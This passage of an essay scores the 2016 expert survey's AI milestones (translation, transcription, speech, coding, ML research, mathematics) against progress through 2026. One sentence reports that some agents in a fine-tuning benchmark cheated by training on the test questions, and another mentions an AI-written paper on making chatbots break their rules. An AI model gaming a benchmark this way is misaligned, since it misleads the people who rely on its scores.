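- read a passage aloud so well that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's
- provide telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more than they do

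In 2023, Levermore and Alexander both judged that AI had met only the transcription milestone. The table gives the 2016 panel's forecasts and the verdicts as of late 2026.

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 3, 7, 15 | mid-2023 | late (November 2025) | on time (March 2023) |
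| New language from films | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | overdue | early (May 2022) |
| New language from one document | 10, 20, 50 | mid-2036 | not yet due | not yet due |
| Transcription in noise | 5, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | early (February 2024) | early (September 2022) |
| Reading aloud | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | overdue | on time (September 2025) |
| Telephone banking | 3, 6, 10 | mid-2022 | overdue | overdue |

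### Ordinary translation

"Most popular languages" could mean the majority of popular languages or the languages with the most speakers. The full wording, in an appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper, includes difficult languages "like Czech, Chinese and Arabic". Czech has only about ten million native speakers, so the first meaning fits better. A grader can therefore ignore poor results in Icelandic but not in Arabic. The required skill is modest, since many people fluent in two languages translate clumsily.

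Claims that machines translate as well as people go back to March 2018, when Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news articles. Other researchers soon disputed this. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the usual problem was that inexperienced raters gave a single score to isolated sentences. A sentence can look fine by itself but call a company by a different name than the previous sentence did. When professional translators could see the surrounding text and marked the errors in translations from a 2020 contest, they clearly preferred the human translations.

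That contest is part of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, and its 2025 round is the best evidence on this milestone. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report human evaluations for 16 language pairs. The organisers picked difficult texts and gave the systems whole documents. For most pairs, professional annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. They also scored translations by professional translators for 15 of the pairs, without special treatment. Some of the average scores were:

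| From English into | Professional translators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the professionals in ten pairs. In one of these, Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 and the professionals 9.6, but both scores are too low for the difference to mean anything. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian dialect, which may partly explain Gemini's poor result in Egyptian Arabic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within four points of the professionals in all three languages the survey names. An untrained bilingual would probably score lower than a professional, so this single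 system very likely meets the survey's standard in all three.

The scores have weaknesses. One person did all the Czech scoring. The 39 annotators for Chinese agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of 0.23). The texts were opinion articles, social media posts, transcripts of online videos and a piece of amateur fiction, with no contracts or medical leaflets. The fiction scored highest, but annotators who look for errors may not penalise a translation that loses the author's voice. The 2025 round didn't test translation into English, although this is usually the easier direction for language models.

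On a strict reading, AI met the milestone more than two years late, in November 2025, when these results came out. Even if a lab could have met it a year earlier, it would still have been late.

The milestone could generously be dated to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human translators of different levels of experience, on news, technology and biomedical texts in English, Chinese, Russian and Hindi. GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators and more than senior ones. A junior translator is better than the survey requires, so the milestone would have been met about three months before the median answer and more than a year before the aggregate date of mid-2024.

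### A new language from films

The subtitles in this task are in the new language, so the films supply speech, matching text and pictures, but no translation. The system may also use the usual training data for other languages, including texts in two languages.

Google showed that a model can learn to translate text in a language without any translated examples in that language. In May 2022 it added 24 languages to Google Translate, including Bhojpuri and Quechua, using a model trained only on untranslated text in those 24. Google trained the same model to translate languages with plenty of translated text, and to restore missing parts of sentences in all the languages, including the new ones. Because languages have a lot of structure in common, the model learned to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, which let it translate languages it had never been trained to translate.

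The speech half is easier because developers routinely train transcription systems on recordings paired with text in the same language, and subtitled films provide both. A lab could train a transcriber on the films, use the subtitles as untranslated text for a Google-style translation model, and run the transcriber's output through that model.

The survey sets no standard of quality for this task and makes no comparison with people, so on a generous reading AI met the milestone in May 2022, four years before the median forecast. On a strict reading, the milestone is a few months overdue, because nobody seems to have built the whole system from films alone. The generous reading is probably closer to the intent of the question. Google had the translation method, transcription was a mature technology and the task assumes unlimited films, so a rich lab could probably have combined them within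 a year.

### A new language from one document

The milestone about a newly discovered language is much harder, because the system gets only one document with a translation, which the survey compares to the Rosetta Stone. Respondents were told to assume that the language is difficult and that every word in the new text appears in the translated document.

A test that Tanzer and colleagues released in 2023 is a good approximation. It uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers on an island off western New Guinea. Kalamang is almost absent from the web, so a language model can't have learned it in training. The team gave models material from a linguist's grammar, a bilingual word list and a few hundred sentences with translations, then asked them to translate new sentences in both directions. One of the researchers, who didn't know Kalamang beforehand, studied the same material and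 took the same test.

The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results were:

| Direction | Best model (2023) | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire grammar book at once. Google reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. It did worse translating from Kalamang into English, the direction specified in the survey question. A human rater gave its English translations a little over 4 out of 6 and the learner's about 5.5.

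Later in 2024, Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested the book's explanations separately from its example sentences. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences and their translations. The explanations added very little, although many people had taken the original result to mean that a model could learn a language by reading its grammar. An ordinary translation model trained on the examples did about as well as a language model given the book.

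This finding weakens the claim about grammar, but it makes the Kalamang test more relevant to the survey. The models were using translated sentences, and the milestone supplies a translated document without a grammar. However, the examples in a grammar are far more helpful than the sentences in a typical document, because a linguist chose them to illustrate the language.

The milestone also requires the system to match a team of experts, which is a much higher standard than matching a single learner with a textbook, so it is unmet on both readings. It wasn't forecast to be met until 2036, and the median respondent gave it only a 10% chance by mid-2026. A newer model might do better on Kalamang, but the grammar book is free to download, so anyone repeating the test would have to make sure that the model hadn't been trained on it.

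### Transcribing speech in noise

Researchers measure transcription by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In October 2016, a few months after the first survey, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on recorded telephone conversations between Americans, the same as that of professional transcribers. This didn't show that the milestone had been met, because the survey's definition includes noise and a variety of accents. Accents were still a serious problem in 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from five large technology companies on interviews and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

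OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, was much more robust. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the accompanying transcripts, so it learned from all kinds of microphones, rooms and accents. On clearly recorded audiobooks, Whisper and an older system from Meta both got about 2.7% of the words wrong. On recordings of dinner parties, Whisper's error rate was about 26% and the older system's was about 66%.

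An error rate of 26% sounds terrible, but people also mishear a lot at dinner parties, so what matters is how people do on the same recordings. Two studies made that comparison:

- Kim and colleagues (February 2024) tested four systems on English spoken by non-native speakers with noise added. Whisper did as well as human listeners or better. The other three did worse.
- Patman and Chodroff (late 2024) compared native British listeners with several systems, using speech with artificial noise, speech with the sound of a busy pub, and speakers wearing face masks. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except the pub, where it only equalled them.

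The first study nearly matches the wording of the milestone, since it includes foreign accents, noise and ordinary listeners. On a strict reading, AI met the milestone when that study came out, more than two years before the median answer. Whisper's release is the date on a more generous reading. The strict reading would put AI on time instead of early only when compared with the aggregate date, in the spring of 2024.

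The main objection is that Whisper sometimes invents text, which people hardly ever do. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This was more likely in recordings with long silences. A hospital should worry about invented sentences even if the average error rate is low. But the survey milestone is transcription as good as a typical person's, and a typical person in a noisy pub misses far more than 1% of the words.

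### Reading aloud

A loose grader could say that AI met this milestone in December 2017 with Tacotron 2, a Google text-to-speech system trained on about 25 hours of recordings of one professional speaker. Listeners rated how natural recordings sounded on a scale of 1 to 5, giving Tacotron 2 an average of 4.53 and the real speaker 4.58. But when they heard the two versions side by side, they slightly preferred the human one, so they could evidently hear some difference despite the similar ratings.

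More recent experiments ask people directly whether a voice is real. Many use voice clones. To make one, a developer gives a recording of a particular person to a model trained on many speakers, which then reads new text in that person's voice.

In September 2025, Lavan and colleagues published a study in which ordinary listeners heard short voice clips. The listeners judged 58% of the voice clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human, a gap small enough to be chance. They judged only 41% of generic AI voices, which weren't copies of anyone in particular, to be human. Because the listeners were also bad at recognising real speech, the results partly reflect how unsure people have become. Barrington and colleagues, also in 2025, found that people correctly identified an AI voice as artificial about 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

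The survey, however, specifies an expert listener and a voice actor. A casting director or sound engineer might notice odd breathing or intonation that repeats, and more easily in a ten-minute passage than in a clip of a few seconds. A voice actor also does more than read clearly, such as giving the characters in a dialogue different voices. No published experiment seems to have tested expert listeners on full passages read by voice actors and by AI. On a strict reading, the milestone is therefore a few months overdue.

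Under lenient grading that accepts ordinary listeners and short clips, the milestone was met in September 2025, which is on time. It would count as early if a lab could have done it a year before. The panel's forecast therefore looks about right or slightly cautious, unless experts turn out to be much better listeners than everyone else.

### Telephone banking

The survey's telephone banking milestone requires a system that handles whatever the caller needs without annoying people more than a human operator would. Banks have long had automated menus for checking a balance, but the survey's examples are one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website. The median respondent expected such a system to be feasible by mid-2022, and gave it a 90% chance by mid-2026.

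Tests of AI agents suggest that the difficult part is following the company's rules and making the right changes to an account. In June 2024 Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, released a test called tau-bench. A language model plays a customer, and the agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes records. The agent passes only if the records are right at the end. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the online shop part of the test, it had less than a one-in-four chance of completing the same task eight times in a row. The second result is more worrying for a bank, which has to handle the same request correctly thousands of times.

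In early 2026, Sierra published a voice version of the test. The best text-based model completed about 85% of the tasks, but voice agents completed only 31–51% in quiet conditions and 26–38% with background noise and a range of accents. Sierra also added a banking test in which the agent had to search about 700 documents for the right policy. The best text-based models passed only about a quarter of those tasks. Stronger models released since then may score much higher. Sierra didn't have human operators do the same tasks, so the scores don't measure how far the agents were from the survey's standard.

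Voice agents do better on calls with a predictable structure. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied an experiment in which a company assigned some of about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by AI got 12% more job offers than those interviewed by human recruiters, and when applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. This is good evidence that an AI on the telephone needn't annoy people. But a call to a bank is less predictable than an interview, because the customer, rather than the agent, decides what it is about.

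Companies' own results have been mixed. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, said that within a month its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cutting costs, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again. Because the assistant worked by text, it would only partly replace telephone banking even if Klarna's figures were right.

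In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls to its staff by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer telephones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and let the workers keep them.

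### Does a failed deployment show that a task isn't feasible?

The bank's reversal alone is very weak evidence about feasibility. The survey asks what one of the best-resourced AI labs could build in a year, and a bank's first voice bot may be far worse than that. The bank also never published how well the bot handled individual calls. It may have answered simple questions well while total calls rose for some other reason. The bank admitted misjudging how many staff it needed, which doesn't show whether a machine could do their work.

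A successful deployment wouldn't prove feasibility either, because a company might accept worse service to cut costs, as Klarna apparently did for a while.

The general absence of success is stronger evidence. Few labs had reason to spend a year on folding shirts, but banks employ many people to answer telephones, and the leading AI companies sell voice systems for this work. A company whose system could match human operators on every kind of call would have a strong reason to prove it. The obvious way would be to assign incoming calls at random to an AI or a person and compare how many problems each solved and how many callers complained. No bank seems to have published such a comparison covering the full range of calls.

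The lack of reports could have other explanations. Banks have to check callers' identities and guard against fraud, so they may be slow to let even a capable AI change accounts. A lab may also have a good enough system that no bank has yet been willing to use. But the voice tests of early 2026 suggest that ability was still a problem. The milestone is overdue on both readings, by more than four years against the median answer. It is also the panel's clearest mistake among these six, because the date by which the median respondent was 90% confident has passed too.

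## Writing code and carrying out machine-learning projects

The 2016 survey had two programming tasks, and both are about sorting a list of numbers. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to:

- write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work
- learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution

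Quicksort picks one number from the list, moves the smaller numbers in front of it and the larger ones behind it, then does the same to each part until everything is in order.

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Median answer in 2022 | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithms in Python | 3, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | 2025 | early (March 2023) | early (July 2021) |
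| Sorting long lists | 3, 5, 10 | mid-2021 | 2027 | overdue | on time (July 2020) |

Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had met both the Python and sorting milestones. Alexander agreed in Asterisk, dating the Python milestone to 2021 and the sorting one to 2022. They were probably right about Python, but their verdict on sorting is doubtful.

### Codex and the Python task

In July 2021, OpenAI described Codex, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters that it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training method was the same as for prose. A programmer could type a function's name and a sentence about what it should do, and Codex would write the code.

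OpenAI's test, HumanEval, scores a model's code by running it. Comparing the code with a reference answer would be misleading, because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, each with a description and about eight checks that the finished function must pass. OpenAI's staff wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to most public exercises.

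Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one passing solution for 70.2% of them. It would have solved nearly all of them if every attempt at every problem had a 28.8% chance of success, so it was reliable on some problems and almost never solved others. It was also less likely to solve a problem whose description chained more steps together.

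Quicksort is a single well-known algorithm, so it was one of the easy problems. On a generous reading, Codex met the milestone in July 2021, almost five years before the median forecast. A stricter grader might require a model that seldom fails at this level, and could date the milestone to March 2023, when GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Nobody seems to have published results for the survey's exact test, which shows the system lists partway through sorting instead of a description in English. But many HumanEval problems are harder, and anyone can try the survey's test on a chatbot.

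The more serious objection, from Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, concerns the word "only". He argued that language models don't count for either sorting task. Codex had much more than a definition and some examples, because it had trained on millions of files of public code, surely including many copies of quicksort. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives after training. He pointed to the StarCraft task, where the system plays "given a video of the screen" but can surely train on other things too.

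The survey's wording gives Stein-Perlman some support. The task about subtitled films also uses the phrase "given only", but there the organisers add that the system may have training data for other languages. They would not have needed to add this if "given only" did not apply to training. They added nothing similar to the Python task.

On Stein-Perlman's reading, the milestone has been overdue since mid-2026, but only because no lab has removed sorting code from a model's training data and run the test. Language models probably already have the ability. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model writes short Python programs, another program scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve on. FunSearch found new rules for packing items into bins that beat the standard ones, so a language model can help produce readable code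 for a method it can't simply have copied.

The 2022 panel still put the Python task three years away. GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, to the general public on 21 June 2022, while the survey was open. Some respondents may have read the task as Stein-Perlman does, in which case 2025 was a reasonable answer. It seems more likely that most answered quickly and didn't connect the question with a product they could already buy. By October 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the panel expected this task sooner than any of the other 38, but still placed it in the future.

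### Sorting lists longer than any in training

In 2015 researchers at Google showed that a network called a Neural GPU could learn addition from examples of short numbers and then add much longer ones correctly. Sorting had proved harder. Another network could sort only after training on a record of every step a sorting program takes, which reveals most of the method. The survey milestone requires a network to work out the method itself.

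Levermore based his verdict on a sorting program from 2020 that handled up to a billion numbers and ran more than three times as fast as a standard one. The program learned how the numbers were distributed, which let it guess roughly where each should go, but it did not learn to sort. Human programmers supplied the form of the solution by writing the steps that moved each number to its estimated position and corrected the mistakes.

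A better candidate is a DeepMind system that Li and colleagues described in July 2020. They first trained a network to imitate the steps of an ordinary sorting program, then rewarded it for using fewer operations. It made no mistakes on lists of any length they tried, including lists far longer than those in training, and used fewer operations than quicksort. On a generous reading, this met the milestone about eleven months before the median answer, but the strict reading excludes it because the network began by copying a program that could already sort.

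In 2023 Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained a network using only unsorted lists and their sorted versions, which meets the condition that the DeepMind system fails. They reported large improvements on sorting. However, the network was trained on lists of 16 numbers and tested on lists of 64, which are hardly "much larger". It also needed a lot of computation for such short lists.

On a strict reading, the milestone is therefore overdue, even measured against the date by which the median respondent was 90% confident it would be met. The delay is weak evidence of how hard the task is, because ordinary programs already sort well and the best-funded labs had moved on to language models by the forecast date.

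### The five projects added in 2023

The five projects leave much less room for argument about what counts as learning. In each, a person gives the system a short description or a set of specifications, and the system must finish the project without more human input. Grace and colleagues give aggregate dates for these projects, so the verdicts below use those dates instead of the median answer.

| Project | Aggregate date (2023) | Strict reading | Generous reading |
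|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | early (March 2026) | early (2025) |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | 2028 | early (March 2026) | early (March 2026) |
| Find and patch a flaw in a widely used open-source project | by 2033 | early (August 2025) | early (August 2025) |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | not yet due | early (December 2025) |
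| Run a study and write an acceptable paper | 2042 | not yet due | early (May 2025) |

The panel expected 33 of the tasks within ten years, and the security task was the last of these. It expected six to take longer, including the replication (12 years) and the new paper (19 years). The forecast dates for all five projects are still in the future, so an early success could show that the panel was too cautious, but it is too soon to tell whether the panel was too hopeful.

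Most of the progress since 2023 has come from coding agents, which are language models connected to a computer. An agent reads files, runs commands, checks the output, edits the code and tries again, often hundreds of times. In the same month as the 2023 survey, researchers at Princeton released SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix problems reported in twelve Python projects and checks the fixes with the projects' own tests. The best model fixed about 2%. By late 2025, the best agents fixed about 80% of a subset of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. Some of this improvement is misleading, because the original fixes are public and the models may have seen them in training. Even so, progress was very fast soon after the panel made its forecasts.

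### Finding and fixing security flaws

The milestone requires a system to find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. In November 2024 Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a database program used on almost every phone. SQLite's developers wrote the patch on the day they heard about the error, so Big Sleep met only half of the milestone.

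In August 2025, systems built by seven teams both found and repaired flaws in large open-source programs at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. No one could help a system once the round began. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and wrote patches for 11 of them.

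The survey limits how much help a person gives the system, not how a lab builds it. The systems therefore qualify, although a strict grader could object that the teams had spent two years designing them for one purpose, while the survey describes someone typing a sentence. Both readings put the milestone in August 2025, more than seven years earlier than the panel forecast. General-purpose models were soon finding flaws too. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release.

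### Building a payment website

Building a payment site is a more ordinary job, and by 2025 several companies sold it as a service. Website builders such as Lovable and Replit let a customer describe a shop in plain words and get a working site connected to Stripe, which processes card payments. Customers usually asked for corrections, and corrections count as human input, so this supports only the generous reading, which allows such input.

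The difficult part of this milestone is security. In February 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere published BaxBench, which tests whether models can write the server side of a web application that works and withstands attack. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code 62% of the time. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs, which therefore would not meet the milestone.

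This is less damaging than it looks, partly because a site that uses Stripe sends its customers' card numbers straight to Stripe, which leaves the agent much less to protect. The survey's phrase "secure payment integration" allows for this. The models also improved. In Stripe's own test of agents on realistic web projects, published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the tasks that covered both the visible pages and the server. Those tasks started from existing code, but a new site is usually easier to build because there is nothing to break.

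March 2026 is therefore a fair date on the strict reading. Someone who requires an independent security audit of a complete site might choose a later date. But agents were finding security flaws in Firefox that same month, so a lab that had a year could surely have used one agent to attack a site that another had built.

### Fine-tuning a language model

The fine-tuning milestone has an unusually clear pass mark, because the model only has to do better than before on a benchmark chosen in advance. PostTrainBench, which researchers in Tübingen and their colleagues published in March 2026, is almost the same test. It gives an agent a small open language model, one powerful graphics chip, a benchmark and ten hours. The agent has to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and return an improved model.

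The best agents improved their models substantially. Averaged over the benchmarks, the top agent's models scored about 23%, compared with about 51% for the versions that the models' own developers had fine-tuned. The milestone doesn't require agents to do as well as the developers. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions, which can raise a model's score without making it more capable. The researchers checked for cheating, and the gains did not depend on it.

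The agents' instructions were longer than one sentence because they included the rules, which seems a small departure from the milestone. AI met this milestone nearly two years before the aggregate forecast date, and since one test was enough to show it, a lab could probably have done it some time earlier.

### Replicating a paper

The verdict on replication depends on whether the system may use the original authors' code. The survey requires the replication to meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event in which people check published results and report which claims held up. Participants may reuse the authors' code or write their own.

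PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can rebuild 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch. The papers' authors helped break each one into small requirements, 8,316 in all. The best agent in the main comparison met about 21% of them, weighted by importance. With a different set-up, o1 reached 24%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students scored 41% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 27%. In late 2025 a group at the University of Hong Kong reported 73.5% for a system called DeepCode and said that it slightly outscored the PhD students. That score covers only the quality of the code, not whether running it gives the published results.

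CORE-Bench, from Princeton, is easier and closer to the survey's standard. The agent receives a paper's code and data, must install and run the code, and then answers questions about the results. At the benchmark's release in September 2024, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 its makers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, which rose to 95% after they corrected grading errors. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine, so only some resemble a study from a machine-learning conference.

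With generous grading, the milestone could be counted as met in December 2025, about ten years earlier than forecast, but under a strict reading the forecast date has not yet arrived. A good report for the challenge must also judge which of a paper's claims matter and what extra experiment would test them, and no AI system seems to have had such a report accepted. This could change quickly, since submitting one would be easy.

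### Writing a paper that reviewers would accept

The survey's milestone is a paper "of a quality that could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference". The word "could" makes this easier than it sounds. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent several hundred submissions to two committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A middling paper therefore has a fair chance of being accepted, and one acceptance is weak evidence that a system can write good papers.

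Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, carried out the best-known trial. Its AI Scientist-v2 generates an idea, writes and runs the experiments, draws the graphs and writes the paper. In early 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference. Reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept most submissions, though, while the main conference accepts less than a third. Sakana's staff had also picked the three papers from a larger batch, and said none of them was good enough for the main conference.

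In May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that a paper by its AI system, Zochi, had been accepted to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. The paper describes a way to make chatbots break their rules over the course of a conversation, and reviewers scored it highly. According to Intology, people made the figures and fixed the citations and formatting. This account comes from a company with a product to sell and leaves some doubt about how much its staff steered the work. On a generous reading, the paper meets the milestone 17 years early.

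The evidence from 2026 is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS projects, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the projects' original researchers judged the results and rejected both. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

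Two projects are a very small sample, and judges who have already answered a question may be stricter than a conference reviewer who is new to it. But this is a better test of the milestone than Sakana's or Intology's, because the questions came from outside, no company chose its best attempt, and the judges knew the subject thoroughly. The outcome also fits the replication results, where agents do well when someone else has decided what to run and worse when they must decide themselves.

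On the strict reading, the milestone is not due until 2042. The panel seems to have been right that this task is the hardest of the five, but 19 years looks far too long now that AI can do the engineering. The panel expected the AI researcher's whole job to be automated even later.

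## Mathematics: the Putnam contest, publishable theorems and unsolved problems

A proof is either right or wrong, so mathematical milestones ought to be easier to grade than machine-learning papers. Three of the four here date from 2016 and the last was added in 2023. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to:

- perform as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada
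- "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals could publish, "including generating the theorems to prove"
- spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it, for example by experimenting with a ball in a game engine and stating Newton's laws of motion
- solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones without more input from humans

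The survey's first example for the last task is the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000.

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Median answer in 2022 | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest | 15, 35, 55 | mid-2051 | 2027 | early (December 2025) | early (November 2025) |
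| Publishable theorems | 10, 50, 90 | mid-2066 | 2037 | not yet due | early (October 2026) |
| Equations of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | 2027 | on time (October 2025) | early (before the survey) |
| Long-standing open problem | not asked | after 2047 (2023 aggregate) | not asked | early (May 2026) | early (January 2026) |

### Forecasts that fell before anything had happened

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date for the Putnam contest moved 24 years earlier and the date for publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, according to figures in Asterisk. The dates for most other milestones moved later. Alexander and Levermore both marked the two mathematics milestones as unmet in 2023.

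The 2022 panel was probably reacting to partial progress. In February 2022 OpenAI described a program that could prove some olympiad problems. At the end of June, while the survey was open, Google announced Minerva, a language model that correctly answered about half of a collection of high-school competition problems, up from about 7% for the best earlier result without outside tools.

The 2016 dates also come from few people. Grace and colleagues received 45 answers on the Putnam contest and 31 on theorems, split between the two forms of the question. But the aggregate dates were 2050 for the Putnam and 2059 for theorems, so the respondents asked about fixed years hardly predicted earlier dates.

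The 2023 panel also answered cautiously. The order in which Grace and colleagues rank the milestones implies that the aggregate date for publishable theorems fell between 2042 and 2047. The date for solving the open problem was later than 2047, the year by which the same panel gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task. The two forecasts can be reconciled, because a machine could be a better mathematician than any person and still fail at a problem that no one has solved.

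### From olympiad medals to the Putnam contest

The first strong contest results came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for high-school students. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the answers. People had first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems took up to three days on a single problem, while students get nine hours for all six.

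A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and kept to the students' time limits. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its own. Both models still fell some way short of the survey's standard, which is to match the best entrants, because more than twenty students scored higher that year.

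Entrants in the Putnam contest have six hours to solve 12 problems worth ten points each. In 2024 the median score was 2 out of 120 and the top score was 90. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 on the 2024 paper. This met the milestone on a generous reading, but DeepSeek arranged the marking, and the problems and their solutions had been online for almost a year.

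Neither objection applies to the December 2025 contest. Axiom, a Californian start-up, gave its prover the new problems on the day of the exam. The company reported that the system solved eight during the contest hours and the other four over the following days. ByteDance reported that its prover solved 11 of the 12 within nine hours.

Neither result needed human markers, because the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A user states the theorem precisely in code and then writes the proof in code too. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows logically from the previous ones and rejects the whole proof if any step fails, so it catches gaps that a human marker might miss. Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the one on the exam paper, which is fairly easy for a contest problem.

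No student can beat a full set of correct proofs, and the survey sets no time limit, so December 2025 is a fair date on the strict reading. Requiring the contest's six-hour limit would make the date later, but not by much at the rate these systems were improving. Either way, AI reached the milestone about 25 years before the 2016 median forecast and more than a year before the 2022 one.

### Problems that nobody had solved

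In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians that were meant to be harder than contest problems. The best models at the time scored under 2%. Epoch later added a tier of research-level problems, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them. These scores are weaker evidence about the survey's milestones than they seem, because each FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a number, so a model can score without giving a proof. OpenAI also paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of the problems.

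Problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test, because nobody knew the answers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of them on his website. His list closely fits the milestone's wording, "given a list of long-standing unsolved problems". In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, but it had only found solutions that were already in print. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a prover from the start-up Harmonic solved one that did seem to be open. Terence Tao, who had been following these attempts, described the solution as more or less autonomous. On a generous reading, that met the milestone, though Tao has warned that many problems on the list are obscure and had received little attention.

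The unit distance problem is well known. It asks how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this on its own. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* (2026), prominent mathematicians checked the proof, including several who had criticised the company's earlier claim. Only OpenAI can confirm how little help the model had. But the proof has been checked by outsiders, the problem had been open for 80 years, and the survey mentions the Millennium problems only as examples. May 2026 is therefore the best date for the milestone on the strict reading, more than twenty years before the aggregate forecast.

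### The Navier–Stokes claim

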